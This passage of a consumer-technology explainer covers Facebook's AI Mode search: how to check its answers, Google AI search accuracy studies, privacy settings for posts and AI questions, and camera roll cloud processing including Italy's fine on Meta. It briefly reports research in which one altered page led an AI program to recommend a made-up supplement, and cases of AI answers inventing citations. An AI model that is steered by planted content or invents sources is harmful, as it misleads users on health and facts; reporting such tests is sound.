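|---|---|---|
| Open the cited post | It does not seem to exist | The citation is invented, or the post has gone |
| Read the hours on the pool's Facebook page | Nothing suggests a weekend closure | The cited page does not support the claim |
| Look at the date | There is no post to date | An old closure notice remains possible |
| Confirm the place | No sign of a mix-up with another pool | Wrong location is unlikely |
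| Consider who gains | A pool has no reason to advertise a false closure | A planted post is unlikely |
| Compare the pool's own website | Open on Saturday | The claim is false for Saturday |

Johnson made the first two checks and the last one; the others are inferences from the article. The checks don't establish the cause. The model may have invented the post or received an old notice that the pool has since deleted. It may also have misread the table of hours and attached the wrong citation. The article does not mention Sunday's hours, so the claim could be half right.

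A family deciding whether to pack swimming things doesn't need to know the cause. They could have settled the question for Saturday on the website alone in less than a minute, so when a fact has an official source, it makes sense to check that first and skip the posts. Opening the posts matters more for a recommendation, because no official page can confirm that a restaurant is pleasant with small children.

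A false "closed" is also harder to discover than a false "open", because someone who believes the pool is closed stays home instead of going there and finding out. Negative claims are therefore worth checking even when acting on them seems safe.

### Asking the same question again

Running a query twice is a poor way to check an answer, because a good result can disappear along with an error. In the Minneapolis example, the misplaced coffee shop was missing from the second run, but the barbecue restaurant, the best find, also appeared in only one of the two runs. A user who trusted only the places on both lists would have missed it.

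Goyal and colleagues measured where such differences come from in Reddit Answers by running their whole set of questions three times, about five hours apart. Two runs used exactly the same source posts in 41.8% of comparisons for questions from large communities and 24.6% for questions from smaller ones. The text of the answers was nearly identical about 90% of the time for the large communities when the sources matched, but in only one of 8,657 comparisons when the sources differed.

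Most of the variation therefore came from retrieval, before the model wrote anything. The same is probably true of AI Mode, although Meta hasn't published enough to confirm it. That would explain why agreement between two runs is weak evidence, since the second answer may use the same sources and repeat their mistakes. Repeating a query is a good way to collect more suggestions, but each new one needs its own check.

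### Questions that suit the tool

AI Mode is most useful when the user wants to know about other people's experiences. Nobody publishes an official answer to which playground has shade in the afternoon, whether a campsite is noisy, or what to order at a new noodle place. For these questions, several opinions are better than one, and a bad tip usually wastes an hour. The two good finds in Minneapolis answered questions like these.

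Even then, the written answer may not show how little evidence supports it. Goyal and colleagues compared answers with the comments they quoted, using 1,000 of their questions. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments but only 0.06% of the answers. A comment like "I parked behind the library and never got a ticket" could become "park behind the library", which sounds like a rule. Reading the original comments shows whether the advice is based on one person's experience or many people's.

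AI Mode is a poor fit for health questions, because a wrong answer can do serious harm and the person asking often can't recognize one. The Next Web points out that Facebook Groups contain medical advice from unqualified strangers. Health communities are also a target for promotion. After early publicity about the manipulation research, a Reddit community for medical supplements realized that it was under attack and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then ran a simulation with 460 risky supplement questions and found that one altered page could lead a program to recommend a made-up compound 10% of the time. Posts can still tell someone what recovery from an operation felt like, but a doctor or pharmacist should decide the dose of any medicine.

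The right answer to a question about money also depends on the country. The smaller communities in the Reddit study included ones for New Zealand personal finance and Australian law. For questions from the smaller communities, about two-thirds of the posts used in the answers came from larger ones. Goyal and colleagues didn't count how many of those posts came from another country, but a tax question could get advice that is correct in a different country. They had also removed details such as nationality from most questions, which would increase this risk. A user should therefore always name the country, but the tax office or the contract is still the final authority.

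AI Mode can help someone discover a pool, but there is little reason to rely on it for the pool's opening hours. Although the stakes are low, opening hours have a single correct answer, they change, and the business publishes them.

### What tests of Google's AI search found

Google's AI search has had much more testing. Its two main features are AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, and Google's AI Mode, which holds a conversation. The most quoted figure, which The Next Web used in its story about Facebook, is that AI Overviews are about 91% accurate.

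The figure comes from Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi asked Google questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote, each with a known answer. Oumi recorded each overview and the passages it cited. It then used the language model GPT-5 to check whether the answer was correct, and its own model to check whether the cited passages supported each claim.

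Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews written with Gemini 3, the Google model then in use. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their citations. Another 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. The cited passages supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in the overviews.

In this study, an overview counts as correct if it answers the question asked, even if the details it adds are wrong. The pool answer likewise attached a false detail to a reasonable suggestion, so a score based only on the suggestion would have missed the error.

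An unsupported claim may still be true. Google may have used other parts of a cited page, or sources it didn't list, and Webb acknowledges that Oumi couldn't see what the model had received. Oumi also left out overviews whose citations it couldn't match to exact passages. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the number of searches at 4,326, so the 91% figure covers a filtered minority of them. Oumi also has a commercial interest, since the study advertises its method for detecting hallucinations.

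Google replied that the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reported. It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb responds that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about three percentage points on Google's own corrected version of the questions. That is a fair answer to the first objection but doesn't address the second, because Google's version is a subset of the same questions. Several reports multiplied a 9% error rate by all of Google's traffic to arrive at millions of wrong answers, which assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as a test written to be difficult.

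Oumi also compared overviews from Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on 158 questions for which it had both. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight questions, which could be due to chance. The share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. An AI search tool's answers can therefore become harder to check even as they become more accurate.

Common Sense Media tested both Google features between 19 May and 1 July 2026 and published its assessment on 14 July. Of the 2,624 interactions, 280 concerned recent or invented events and 278 concerned history. The rest covered other subjects, including mental health crises, homework, bias and deepfakes, so the accuracy test was much smaller than the total suggests. The table gives the main results for the 280 interactions about recent or invented events.

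| Test | AI Overviews | Google's AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a known current answer, correct | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| News from the previous few days, fully accurate | about 75% | about 75% |
| Questions with a false premise, premise rejected | about 50% | about 80% |

The false-premise test included questions about events that never happened, such as a Senate vote, and AI Overviews sometimes gave detailed results for them. On real news, the features usually got the general context right but specifics wrong, such as the number of cases in a disease outbreak. In the history tests, 43% of repeated questions produced materially different answers.

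All the test accounts belonged to fictional children aged 11 or 15 in the San Francisco area. The assessment gave Google its lowest rating mainly because of safety failures, such as missed signs of suicidal thinking, so the rating isn't a measure of accuracy. Common Sense Media discloses that its AI safety institute takes some funding from makers of products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence. Google saw a draft and could suggest factual corrections. It has since made changes in response to some of the prompts, but the testers had not verified those changes before publication.

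### Why Google's figures don't give Facebook's error rate

An accuracy rate depends on the questions asked as well as on the tool. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time about places to visit and 70% of the time about opening hours. If four-fifths of the questions are about places, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. If four-fifths are about hours, it is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%. SimpleQA has questions with one short answer, while people may ask AI Mode mostly for ideas, though nobody outside Meta knows the actual mix.

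The sources differ too. Google searches the whole web, and Common Sense Media classed 30% of the citations it examined as high quality, such as government agencies and peer-reviewed research. Another 29% came from user-written platforms, including Facebook. AI Mode on Facebook bases its answers on public posts. The Next Web considers these less reliable than Google's web index, which is plausible for medicine or history but could easily be wrong for a question about which local café tolerates toddlers, where a neighbour may know more than any website. The two companies also use different models and retrieval systems, so it is uncertain which one's answers are more reliable.

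The Google tests are more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. Google's product is mature and has access to better sources, but it still added unsupported details to correct answers, replied confidently to questions with false premises, and changed its answers between runs. Facebook's AI Mode probably has the same problems. Within a handful of queries, Johnson found unsupported details in correct answers and changes between runs.

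No later independent test of AI Mode appears to have come out by early December 2026. A tester could run one without much difficulty by asking about local places in several cities and verifying every address, opening time and citation. If AI Mode's accuracy were near 90%, about 140 randomly chosen answers would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points.

### The case for community answers and the case against

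Meta's case for AI Mode is that it draws on people's own experiences, and independent research supports the idea that such material is hard to find elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues put advice questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, two older OpenAI models, with web search available. Only 18 of the models' 4,932 citations led to Reddit, while tax authorities, health services and hospitals were cited much more often. Those are good sources for the rules on a tax deduction, but not for learning how a family in the same position coped. Google's features cite far more user-written material, so the size of the gap depends on which tool someone would use instead of AI Mode.

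The critics mainly object that a summary makes casual posts seem more authoritative. In a Group, a reader can see that a financial tip comes from an anonymous account, or suspect that a glowing recommendation is a paid promotion. A written answer can repeat the same claims confidently without those clues. The Next Web lists both anonymous financial tips and paid recommendations among the risks.

AI Mode may also leave out disagreement. In the Reddit study, comments that readers had voted down to zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those used in the answers. Many were surely rude or wrong, so leaving them out is often an improvement. Some must have been right but unpopular, and Goyal and colleagues had no way to tell which. Facebook has no equivalent of Reddit's downvote, so AI Mode would have to detect unpopularity from other signals, if it does so at all.

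A longer-term worry is that people will stop writing the posts these answers depend on. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang and Cui (2026) compared Reddit communities that Google's AI Overviews could cite with adult-content communities that it could not. After AI Overviews arrived, daily comments in the first group rose by 12.0% relative to the second, so the summaries seem to have drawn people to those communities. When Google later added its conversational AI Mode, most of that gain disappeared for discussions based on experience.

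The second result is the closer comparison because Facebook's AI Mode also accepts follow-up questions. The comparison is imperfect, since Google was sending visitors to another company's site, while people using Facebook's AI Mode are already on Facebook. But if local Groups did become quieter, AI Mode would have fewer recent posts to draw on, and its tips about cafés and playgrounds would be out of date more often.

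## Controlling what your posts and questions contribute

Meta has not announced a setting that keeps a public post out of AI Mode. Users can still change who sees a post, delete it or, in some countries, object to one kind of use. The effect of each step depends on whether Meta is looking the post up to answer a question or training a model on it.

### Retrieval and training are separate uses

Retrieval looks up posts for each answer, so once a post has left Facebook's index, later answers can't retrieve it. Deleting a post doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, because the model holds no separate copy that Meta could remove.

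For a search tool, it is more urgent to know whether deleted posts stay in the index than whether they stay in "the training data", the question raised in The Next Web's launch story.

Meta says AI Mode retrieves what people say publicly across its apps. Training is covered by Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), whose US version took effect on 16 December 2025. The policy lists public posts, comments and audio as material for developing "AI at Meta", the company's collective name for its generative AI features and the models behind them. It also lists people's exchanges with those features. ConductAtlas' *AI Training on Public Content* (2026) points out that the clause covers AI that Meta develops for third parties as well as for its own products. In a separate account of its training data, Meta says that it collects this material continuously and that the material may include names.

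Old posts contribute too. At an Australian Senate inquiry in 2024, a Meta executive agreed that the company had collected public text and photos going back to 2007, except where people had made them private.

The clause most likely to cover retrieval is a more general one about providing and improving Meta's products. It refers to "content you create", without the word "public". The limit to public posts therefore comes from Meta's description of AI Mode, and Meta could perhaps loosen it without rewriting the clause.

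The table shows what each control does. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from Meta's description, because the company has not explained how AI Mode handles changes.

| Control | Future AI Mode answers | Future training | Models already trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a new post to Friends | Probably keeps it out | Keeps it out | Nothing to undo |
| Change an old public post to Friends | Probably removes it | Probably keeps it out | No effect |
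| Delete a post or comment | Probably removes it | Keeps it out, Meta said in 2024 | No effect |
| Object, where Meta accepts objections | No stated effect | Keeps it out, with exceptions | No effect |

### Audience settings for new and old posts

Every post on a personal profile has an audience, such as Public or Friends. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Online Privacy and Safety Tune Up* recommends limiting future posts to Friends, under "Posts and stories" in Facebook's settings. This also keeps them out of AI training. In 2024, mttaggart, a contributor to a site that reviews terms of service, quoted a passage from Meta's Privacy Center saying that Meta doesn't use posts or comments for training if their audience is anything other than Public (*Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*).

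The "Limit past posts" tool changes years of public posts to Friends in one action. In *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, a guide from a company that sells software for deleting old posts, Saltman lists the tool under Settings & privacy > Settings > Audience and Visibility > Posts and considers it the most valuable step for most people. Posts that should stay public, such as an advert for a small business, are worth identifying first, because you may have to restore them one at a time.

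How quickly a change to a post's audience affects AI Mode depends on when Facebook checks the audience. If it checks when someone asks a question, a post made friends-only a minute earlier is already unavailable. If AI Mode works from a stored copy, the post could remain available until Facebook refreshes that copy. Meta has not disclosed whether AI Mode makes a final check before it answers. In either case, changing the audience cannot withdraw an answer that someone has already read.

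Consumer Reports describes a switch that controls whether search engines outside Facebook link to a profile. It helps against Google searches, but nothing in its wording suggests that it affects Facebook's own search. AI Mode also draws on public Instagram Reels, and Facebook's audience settings don't make an Instagram account private, so someone who uses both apps has to change the settings in each.

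### Groups, comments and private messages

A Group's privacy setting determines who can read its posts. Anyone can read posts in a public Group, so AI Mode can use them, and members can't restrict their posts there to friends. Only members can read posts in a private Group, which should keep those posts out of AI Mode. Facebook shows the setting near the Group's name, and it is worth checking before posting about a neighbour or an illness.

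As far as Meta has disclosed, Group admins can keep discussions out of AI answers only by making the Group private. For a neighbourhood Group, that also hides discussions from newcomers who might have joined after finding a useful one.

A comment on someone else's public post is public too, whatever audience the commenter normally chooses. A person who has always posted to Friends may therefore still have hundreds of public comments under a local newspaper's stories. "Limit past posts" doesn't hide these comments, because it applies only to the user's own posts. The commenter can delete a comment, and the original poster can make the whole discussion friends-only. Meta explicitly includes comments in its training material, but it hasn't explained how AI Mode uses them. Jungco notes a similar problem for employers, whose employees' public comments could become source material for AI answers.

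Private messages are not part of the material Meta says AI Mode uses. Meta also doesn't train on them unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI features. *Facebook AI Privacy Settings Guide* (Martisiute, 2026) found that Messenger's "Allow message sharing" setting, which lets anyone in a chat ask Meta AI to summarize it, was on by default. Turning the setting off disables this for everyone in that chat, but people can still forward messages to Meta AI by hand. Martisiute works for DeleteMe, which sells data removal services.

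### What deletion reaches

Deleting a post should remove it from retrieval, subject to the same doubt about stored copies. Meta's statements about training are harder to reconcile. In 2024 the company said it would not use deleted public posts for future training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). A Meta spokesperson later told PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, that Meta AI could still use a person's past public data after they delete their account.

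Both statements can be true if the spokesperson meant models already trained on the posts. They would conflict if Meta kept datasets from before the deletion and trained new models on them. The privacy policy doesn't settle this because it lets Meta decide case by case how long it needs information. Deleting a post also doesn't remove public posts in which other people quoted it, and those can still be used in both ways.

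Deletion still has an advantage over the other controls because people can use it in any country, and it works on comments that no audience setting can cover.

### The objection form

Meta trains its AI on public posts in the European Union under the legal basis of "legitimate interests", PPC Land (2025) reported. This basis lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who have a right to object. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced the plan in April 2025. The plan covered adults' public posts and comments, and people's questions to Meta AI. Users were to receive notices linking to an objection form.

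PPC Land gave 27 May 2025, the day the new policy took effect, as the deadline for objecting, but according to Fortune (2025), people could still keep their content out after that date. The later someone objects, the more of their posts Meta may already have used.

A British version of the form from July 2025 covers public posts, photos and their captions, comments, and exchanges with Meta's AI features. One objection applies to every account the person has linked in Meta's Accounts Centre, and Meta promises to confirm it by email. Even after an objection, Meta may use public photos and posts that show or mention the person if someone else shared them.

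Martisiute found the objection form in July 2026 by opening Facebook's Privacy Center, then "Privacy topics", "AI at Meta" and "Information you've shared on Meta products". It asked for an email address and an optional explanation, and Meta immediately confirmed that it would honour the objection. Saltman's guide instead goes through "Other types of information" to a narrower form, which deals with data that Meta obtained from third parties. The only checkbox on that form is for people worried about their personal information appearing in an AI response. The form has no option to delete anything, and completing it does not register an objection to training on Facebook posts.

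The right to object depends on where a person lives:

- **European Union and United Kingdom:** Both give people a legal right to object, and Saltman writes that Meta must honour it in most cases. Martisiute notes that Meta's option to put its own interests first applies mainly elsewhere.
- **Switzerland and South Korea:** PolitiFact names both as countries with a standard legal right to opt out of AI training.
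- **Brazil:** Meta already allowed people to opt out in 2024, according to Axios.
- **United States:** No federal law provides a general opt-out. Saltman counts roughly half the states as having no comprehensive privacy law, and ConductAtlas found no direct opt-out in Meta's policy.

The British objection form refers to developing and improving generative AI models but doesn't mention looking posts up. Someone in Leeds who objects but leaves a post public could therefore still find that AI Mode has used it in an answer. The reported US launch doesn't rule this out, because it concerns who can search, and Meta has not disclosed whether it excludes posts from other countries.

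### What regulators and courts have decided

The main European and Brazilian decisions on Meta's use of public posts for AI are about training AI models. Meta set out its first European plan in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* in 2024, and paused it that June at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' personal data. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier to object.

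Britain's Information Commissioner's Office was more cautious when Meta resumed its plans for AI training in Britain in September 2024. The regulator noted that Meta had made it simpler to object, but stressed that it had not approved the training and would monitor it.

In May 2025 the Irish commission let the EU plan proceed after Meta improved its notices, objection form and safeguards. It also required Meta to report on how well the measures worked. Two days later the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to block the training. After a preliminary examination, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already open to search engines and users could object or make them private.

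All these decisions came before AI Mode, and none considered whether Meta may retrieve a named person's post to answer a stranger's question. The Cologne court's reasoning may not easily apply to retrieval, because one safeguard the court relied on was the right to object to training, and Meta has announced no similar objection form for retrieval.

### What Meta has left unanswered

The Next Web reported at launch that Meta had not said whether users or Group admins could opt their public posts out of AI Mode, or what happens to posts that people later delete or make private. Meta does not appear to have answered any of these questions by early December 2026.

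Meta could offer an opt-out that leaves an account public, since it built one for another product a few weeks later. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, which lets anyone create a picture of the owner of a public Instagram account by typing the account's name into a prompt. Meta doesn't notify the owner, but the owner can turn the feature off, as Malwarebytes' *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you* (2026) explains. A similar switch for AI Mode would help people who want neighbours to read their posts but don't want an assistant to summarize them.

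### What Meta does with your questions

People who only search also give Meta information. For example, the question "Which pools near Tacoma have a hoist for my son's wheelchair?" includes a place, an interest, a family member and a fact about a disability.

AI Mode uses Meta AI, so Meta's rules for interactions with "AI at Meta" very probably apply to it. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares the policy of December 2025 with the previous version. Meta now records prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback, and uses them to improve its AI and to personalize both content and advertising. Meta also removed an assurance that it would not share identifying details, such as usernames, with third parties unless the user had put them in a message. The removal doesn't show that Meta has started to share them.

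In an example from Meta, reported by Gizmodo, someone who talks to the assistant about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. The change took effect on 16 December 2025. Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) describes it as ad targeting based on private chats. Proton sells a rival AI assistant, but Meta's policy supports the basic claim. The new rules did not immediately apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, according to Visualping's *Meta Publishes Upcoming Update to Privacy Policy*.

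Meta makes an exception for "information with special protections", including health, religion, political views and sexual orientation. It may use such information to personalize its products but not to show ads. The boundary is uncertain. A question about arthritis treatment is clearly about health, but one about parks with many benches might count as an interest in parks. The category also depends on "applicable laws", so it may vary by location.

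For exchanges with Meta's AI, the objection form covers only training, so it doesn't stop Meta from using them in advertising. Users of the Meta AI app and Vibes, Meta's app for AI-made videos, can also delete their history by going to Settings, "Data & privacy", "Manage your information" and then "Delete all chats and media", according to a Meta help page. The instructions don't mention AI Mode, so users may want to check whether their Facebook questions appear in that history. Meta said in 2024 that it would not train on deleted chats, but it is unclear whether deleting them also removes an interest from someone's advertising profile.

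Leaving out details the search doesn't need is the more dependable precaution. "Pools in Tacoma with a hoist" should find the same posts without mentioning a son. Ordinary Facebook search isn't anonymous either, since Meta also personalizes ads based on the features people use and what they do in them.

### Context, credit and payment

Critics' first objection is that a summary takes a post out of the setting its author wrote it for. Someone might tell 50 neighbours that a plumber is "a crook", knowing that they remember an old quarrel over a fence and will allow for it. A stranger who reads in an AI answer that locals consider the plumber dishonest can't do the same. The author accepted that strangers might see a public post, but probably expected them to see the rest of the discussion too. A link to the source reduces the problem only for readers who open it.

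The Next Web wrote at launch that AI Mode repackages people's contributions without "clear attribution". Johnson later found that it does cite posts, though not always reliably, which somewhat weakens the complaint. Meta promised in April to credit "content creators" but set no date or standard for doing so. It is also unclear whether that term includes Group members who occasionally give advice, or mainly means people who make Reels for a living.

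Crediting people for their posts is practical only when the system retrieves those posts, because it can then identify which ones it used. Meta trains its models on trillions of tokens (small units of text, such as parts of words), so a sentence generated from that training usually has no single author to credit.

Critics are right that Meta has announced no payment to people whose posts supply the answers, though it says its training data includes datasets it has bought or licensed. Its defenders can reply that users get Facebook free and that a typical post is worth very little. If one in ten of the trillion posts in Facebook's 2013 index were public, and Meta set aside $1 billion a year for them, each post would earn one cent a year. Payment per post would be pointless for most people, but that argument doesn't apply to a creator or a large Group whose advice AI Mode uses thousands of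 times, and Meta could count those uses.

### Whether AI Mode helps criminals

Ditter (2026) calls Facebook's new search "a goldmine for cybercriminals" in *Meta’s AI Mode is Turning Your Posts into AI Search Results*, a short video for the German broadcaster DW whose written summary offers no evidence. Dunya News' *New Facebook AI search feature sparks privacy, cybersecurity concerns* (2026) gives a reason: people can now search years-old posts and comments by asking questions, instead of digging through thousands of results. It attributes the warning to unnamed experts and still calls the feature "upcoming", though it was published more than three weeks after the launch.

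Public posts were already open to anyone, and Consumer Reports notes that criminals comb Facebook for birth dates and mothers' maiden names to use in identity theft. The effort this takes helps protect people, but AI search could reduce it. For example, someone whose bank uses a first pet's name as a security question may once have written publicly, "Goodbye Biscuit, my best friend since I was six." Someone using a keyword search would have to guess a word in that post. A search by meaning could match the post to a question about childhood pets, and a language model could pick out the name.

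It is unknown whether AI Mode would do this. Meta may have set it to refuse questions about private individuals, and Johnson's published tests did not include any such questions. A determined criminal could also collect public posts and give them to another AI model, so AI Mode would mainly help criminals who lack the patience or skill to do that.

Users can roughly check their exposure by giving AI Mode their full name and town and asking what people have posted about them. It is safer to leave out the pet's name, because Meta may keep the question. A refusal or an empty answer is only weak evidence that nothing is exposed, since a differently worded question might get an answer and results can change between runs. If the answer contains something sensitive, its sources show which posts to delete or limit first.

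## Letting Facebook suggest collages and videos from your phone

AI Mode uses posts that people have already published, whereas camera roll suggestions start from photos and videos that are still on a phone.

Meta's *New Facebook Feature Suggests Edits and Collages to Share* (2025) argued that many people take pictures but rarely share them, either because they think the pictures aren't good enough or because they don't have time to make something of them. The feature could save a fair amount of work for someone who means to post a monthly recap but never gets round to it.

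### Two switches and a phone permission

Facebook can't open a phone's photo library until the owner grants permission through the phone's operating system, which many people do when they first post a picture. Inside Facebook, a settings page called "Camera roll sharing suggestions" has two more controls. *Meta might be secretly scanning your phone's camera roll* (2025), Jikguard's copy of a ZDNET article, lists both controls by name and describes what they do.

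- **"Get camera roll suggestions when you're browsing Facebook"** lets the app use basic details, such as when the owner took a photo or which videos they marked as favourites, to suggest things to post.
- **"Get creative ideas made for you by allowing camera roll cloud processing"** lets Facebook upload photos and videos to Meta's servers, where its AI makes collages, recaps and restyled pictures.

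The first switch is less intrusive, because Meta says this processing happens on the phone. The second sends copies of unpublished pictures to Meta. The labels vary between versions of the app, so looking for the words "cloud processing" is safer than looking for an exact name.

### From the prompt to a finished collage

Facebook asks the user to "allow cloud processing", often when they start creating a story. A user who taps Allow also accepts Meta's AI terms, according to BusinessGhana's *Facebook is asking to do this to your photos*, a copy of a TechCrunch story from June 2025.

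Facebook then selects photos and videos by time, location or theme. The permission text quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's latest AI feature can scan your phone's camera roll* says Meta will upload them "on an ongoing basis", so a user who agrees once also agrees to uploads of pictures taken later. Nguyen reported in The Verge's *Facebook is starting to feed its AI with private, unpublished photos* that, during the 2025 test, Meta said it would retrieve 30 days of the camera roll at a time, but that themes such as pets, weddings and graduations could include older pictures.

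The software looks for memorable pictures among screenshots and receipts, but Meta has not disclosed how much of this selection happens on the phone. A photo's file usually records the date and often the location, which the app can read without examining the picture. To tell a receipt from a birthday cake, though, software has to analyse the image. The receipt can stay on the phone if the analysis happens there, but it has to be uploaded before Meta's servers can analyse it.

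N.C. Cooperative Extension's *Is Facebook Scanning Your Camera Roll?* (2026) says the app uploads everything on the device but gives no evidence. Meta uses the word "select" instead, though it has not published a limit on how many pictures it selects.

The suggestions appear in Stories, in the Feed and in Memories, Facebook's section for old posts and pictures. Only the phone's owner sees them. The cutout templates that Meta added in June 2026 remove the background around a person or object, so a collage can combine several cutouts. The new transition effects link clips in a video montage.

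To make a collage of the past month's outings with friends, Facebook has to find recent pictures of people and guess which people are friends. Meta has not explained how it does this. It could look for groups of people or for recurring faces, and the second method would involve closer facial analysis.

### What each choice allows Meta to do

The user can ignore a suggestion, save it, edit it or share it. The table shows what each choice means for users in the United States and Canada, according to Meta. "Who can see it" refers to other people on Facebook, not to Meta's staff or contractors.

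| Action | Does media leave the phone? | Who can see it? | May Meta use it to improve its AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline cloud processing | Not through cloud processing | Only the owner | No |
| Allow cloud processing | Yes, repeatedly | Only the owner | No |
| Ignore a suggestion | Already uploaded | Only the owner | No |
| Save a suggestion without editing it | Already uploaded | Only the owner | Probably not |
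| Edit it with Meta's AI tools | Already uploaded | Only the owner, until they share it | Yes |
| Publish it on Facebook | Already uploaded | The audience the owner chooses | Yes |
| Send it to someone in Messenger | Already uploaded | The recipient | Possibly |

Meta said in October 2025 that it wouldn't use the pictures to improve its AI "unless you choose to edit this media with our AI tools, or share". It was unclear whether opting in was enough to trigger the exception. In The Verge's *Facebook’s new button lets its AI look at photos you haven’t uploaded*, Meta spokesperson Mari Melguizo said that uploading pictures doesn't by itself let Meta use them to improve its AI, but that editing a suggestion with Meta's AI tools or publishing it to Facebook does. A restyled picture that Facebook makes by itself should therefore stay out of training if the user ignores it.

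The Messenger entry is uncertain because the announcement says "share", which would include a private message, while Melguizo mentioned only publishing to Facebook.

It is similarly unclear whether Meta may train on a collage posted only to friends. Meta's general rule against training on friends-only posts would exclude the collage, but Melguizo's condition makes no exception for such posts. Meta does not appear to have said which rule applies, so it is safer to assume that it may train on the collage.

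The European condition is worded differently. In Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026), the exception applies when users "publish or share them in interactions with any AI at Meta feature". This could mean that publishing a collage anywhere is enough for the exception to apply, or that only pictures shared with an AI feature count. The difference matters more for a collage posted only to friends than for a public one, since Meta already trains on public posts in Europe unless the person objects.

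A "No" for "Improve AI at Meta" in the table may not rule out every kind of product improvement. During the 2025 test, Meta said it might use camera roll media to improve the suggestions, though not its AI models. Meta has not made clear whether that still applies.

### A user with 2,000 photos

Suppose a woman in Ohio has 2,000 photos on her phone, 150 of them from the past 30 days. She taps Allow, and Facebook uploads 100 of the recent photos and 40 older pictures of her dog for a pets theme. Meta now has copies of 140 photos, or 7% of her library, and the other 1,860 are still only on her phone. These numbers are invented because Meta doesn't publish real ones.

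Facebook offers her three suggestions:

- **A beach collage made from six photos.** She uses Meta's AI to turn the sky into a sunset, dislikes the result and closes it. Meta may use the collage to improve its AI even though nobody else has seen it.
- **A montage of eight dog photos.** She publishes it without changes, so Meta may use this too.
- **A birthday recap made from ten photos.** She ignores it. Meta says it won't use those photos to improve its AI, though it has already analysed them to make the recap.

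Her two actions let Meta use at most 14 photos to improve its AI, or 10% of those uploaded and 0.7% of her library. The number could be lower, because Meta hasn't explained whether the permission covers the original photos or only the finished collage and montage. Meta's stated condition covers only edits made with AI tools, so it would not have applied if she had cropped the beach collage with an ordinary editing tool instead.

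If she keeps taking 150 photos a month and Facebook keeps selecting 100 of them, it will upload another 1,200 to Meta over the following year without asking her again.

### Where Facebook offers it

Meta tested cloud processing in the United States and Canada in mid-2025. The test excluded Illinois and Texas because of their privacy laws, according to Jikguard. Both states restrict how companies collect biometric data such as face scans.

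Meta opened the feature to everyone in the two countries on 17 October 2025 (Perez, 2025, *Facebook’s AI can now suggest edits to the photos*). Meta did not mention Illinois or Texas in its announcement, so it is unclear whether people there can now use it. The feature reached the European Union and the United Kingdom in April 2026.

As of early December 2026, Meta appears to have announced cloud processing only for those places. It said in 2025 that it would test the feature in more countries, but didn't say in its June 2026 announcement where the new templates and effects are available. The settings page is the best way to check a particular account.

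### Reports that the switches were already on

Meta calls these suggestions opt-in, but some people have found the switches on and don't remember agreeing. According to Jikguard, this happened to ZDNET's editorial director. The article's writer also found them on, but vaguely recalled a pop-up and couldn't remember which button they had tapped. Tom's Guide's *A new Facebook feature could secretly be scanning your phone's camera roll* reports that the writer's account did not appear to have cloud processing enabled.

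These reports don't prove that Meta turned on cloud processing without asking, because people often dismiss a pop-up without reading it. The evidence about the browsing switch is much better, because Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tested it on Android phones.

On 14 November 2026 the Garante announced a fine of €805 million ($887 million) against Meta's Irish subsidiary. According to ABC News' *Meta fined $887M in Italy over Android gallery photos, videos on Facebook* (2026), investigators found that the browsing suggestions were on by default and that Facebook used one permission to request gallery access for several functions. Bradbury's *Facebook may have access to your entire photo gallery* (2026) explains that the notice before that permission mentioned only that it would "enable other features". Someone who wanted to post one photo could therefore have turned on suggestions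 from the whole gallery without knowing it.

Meta argued that this feature processed recent photos and basic details, such as dates, entirely on the phone. That defence was unlikely to succeed because, as Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) explains, Italian law requires informed consent for access to information on a phone, even if no data leaves it.

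Meta also replied that users must grant the phone permission before the feature can work, and can change it later. That is true, but it doesn't answer the Garante's complaint that people didn't know what else the permission would turn on. Meta will appeal and considers the fine "disproportionate", according to CNA's *Italy fines Meta US$887 million over Android users' data access* (2026).

The case did not cover cloud processing. *What Did the Photo Permission Open?* (2026), a summary on the little-known website The Watcher's Archive, reports that the investigation did not establish that Meta had transmitted gallery content or trained AI on it. The fine therefore supports the complaint about consent for the browsing switch, but it is not evidence that Meta has misused uploaded pictures.

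The Garante gave Meta 60 days to turn the browsing feature off by default and ask for consent separately. The period starts when Meta receives formal notice, so the deadline had not passed by early December. Until Meta makes the change, Android users in Italy have particular reason to check the switch, even if they never agreed to cloud processing.

### How to turn it off

The switches are in Facebook's mobile app. Users can't change them from a desktop browser, according to AppleInsider's *Meta wants to upload every photo you have to its cloud*.

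1. Open the Facebook app and tap the menu icon or your profile picture.
2. Go to Settings & privacy, then Settings.
3. Scroll to "Camera roll sharing suggestions", which may be under Preferences.
4. Turn off the cloud processing switch, and the browsing switch too if you don't want any suggestions.

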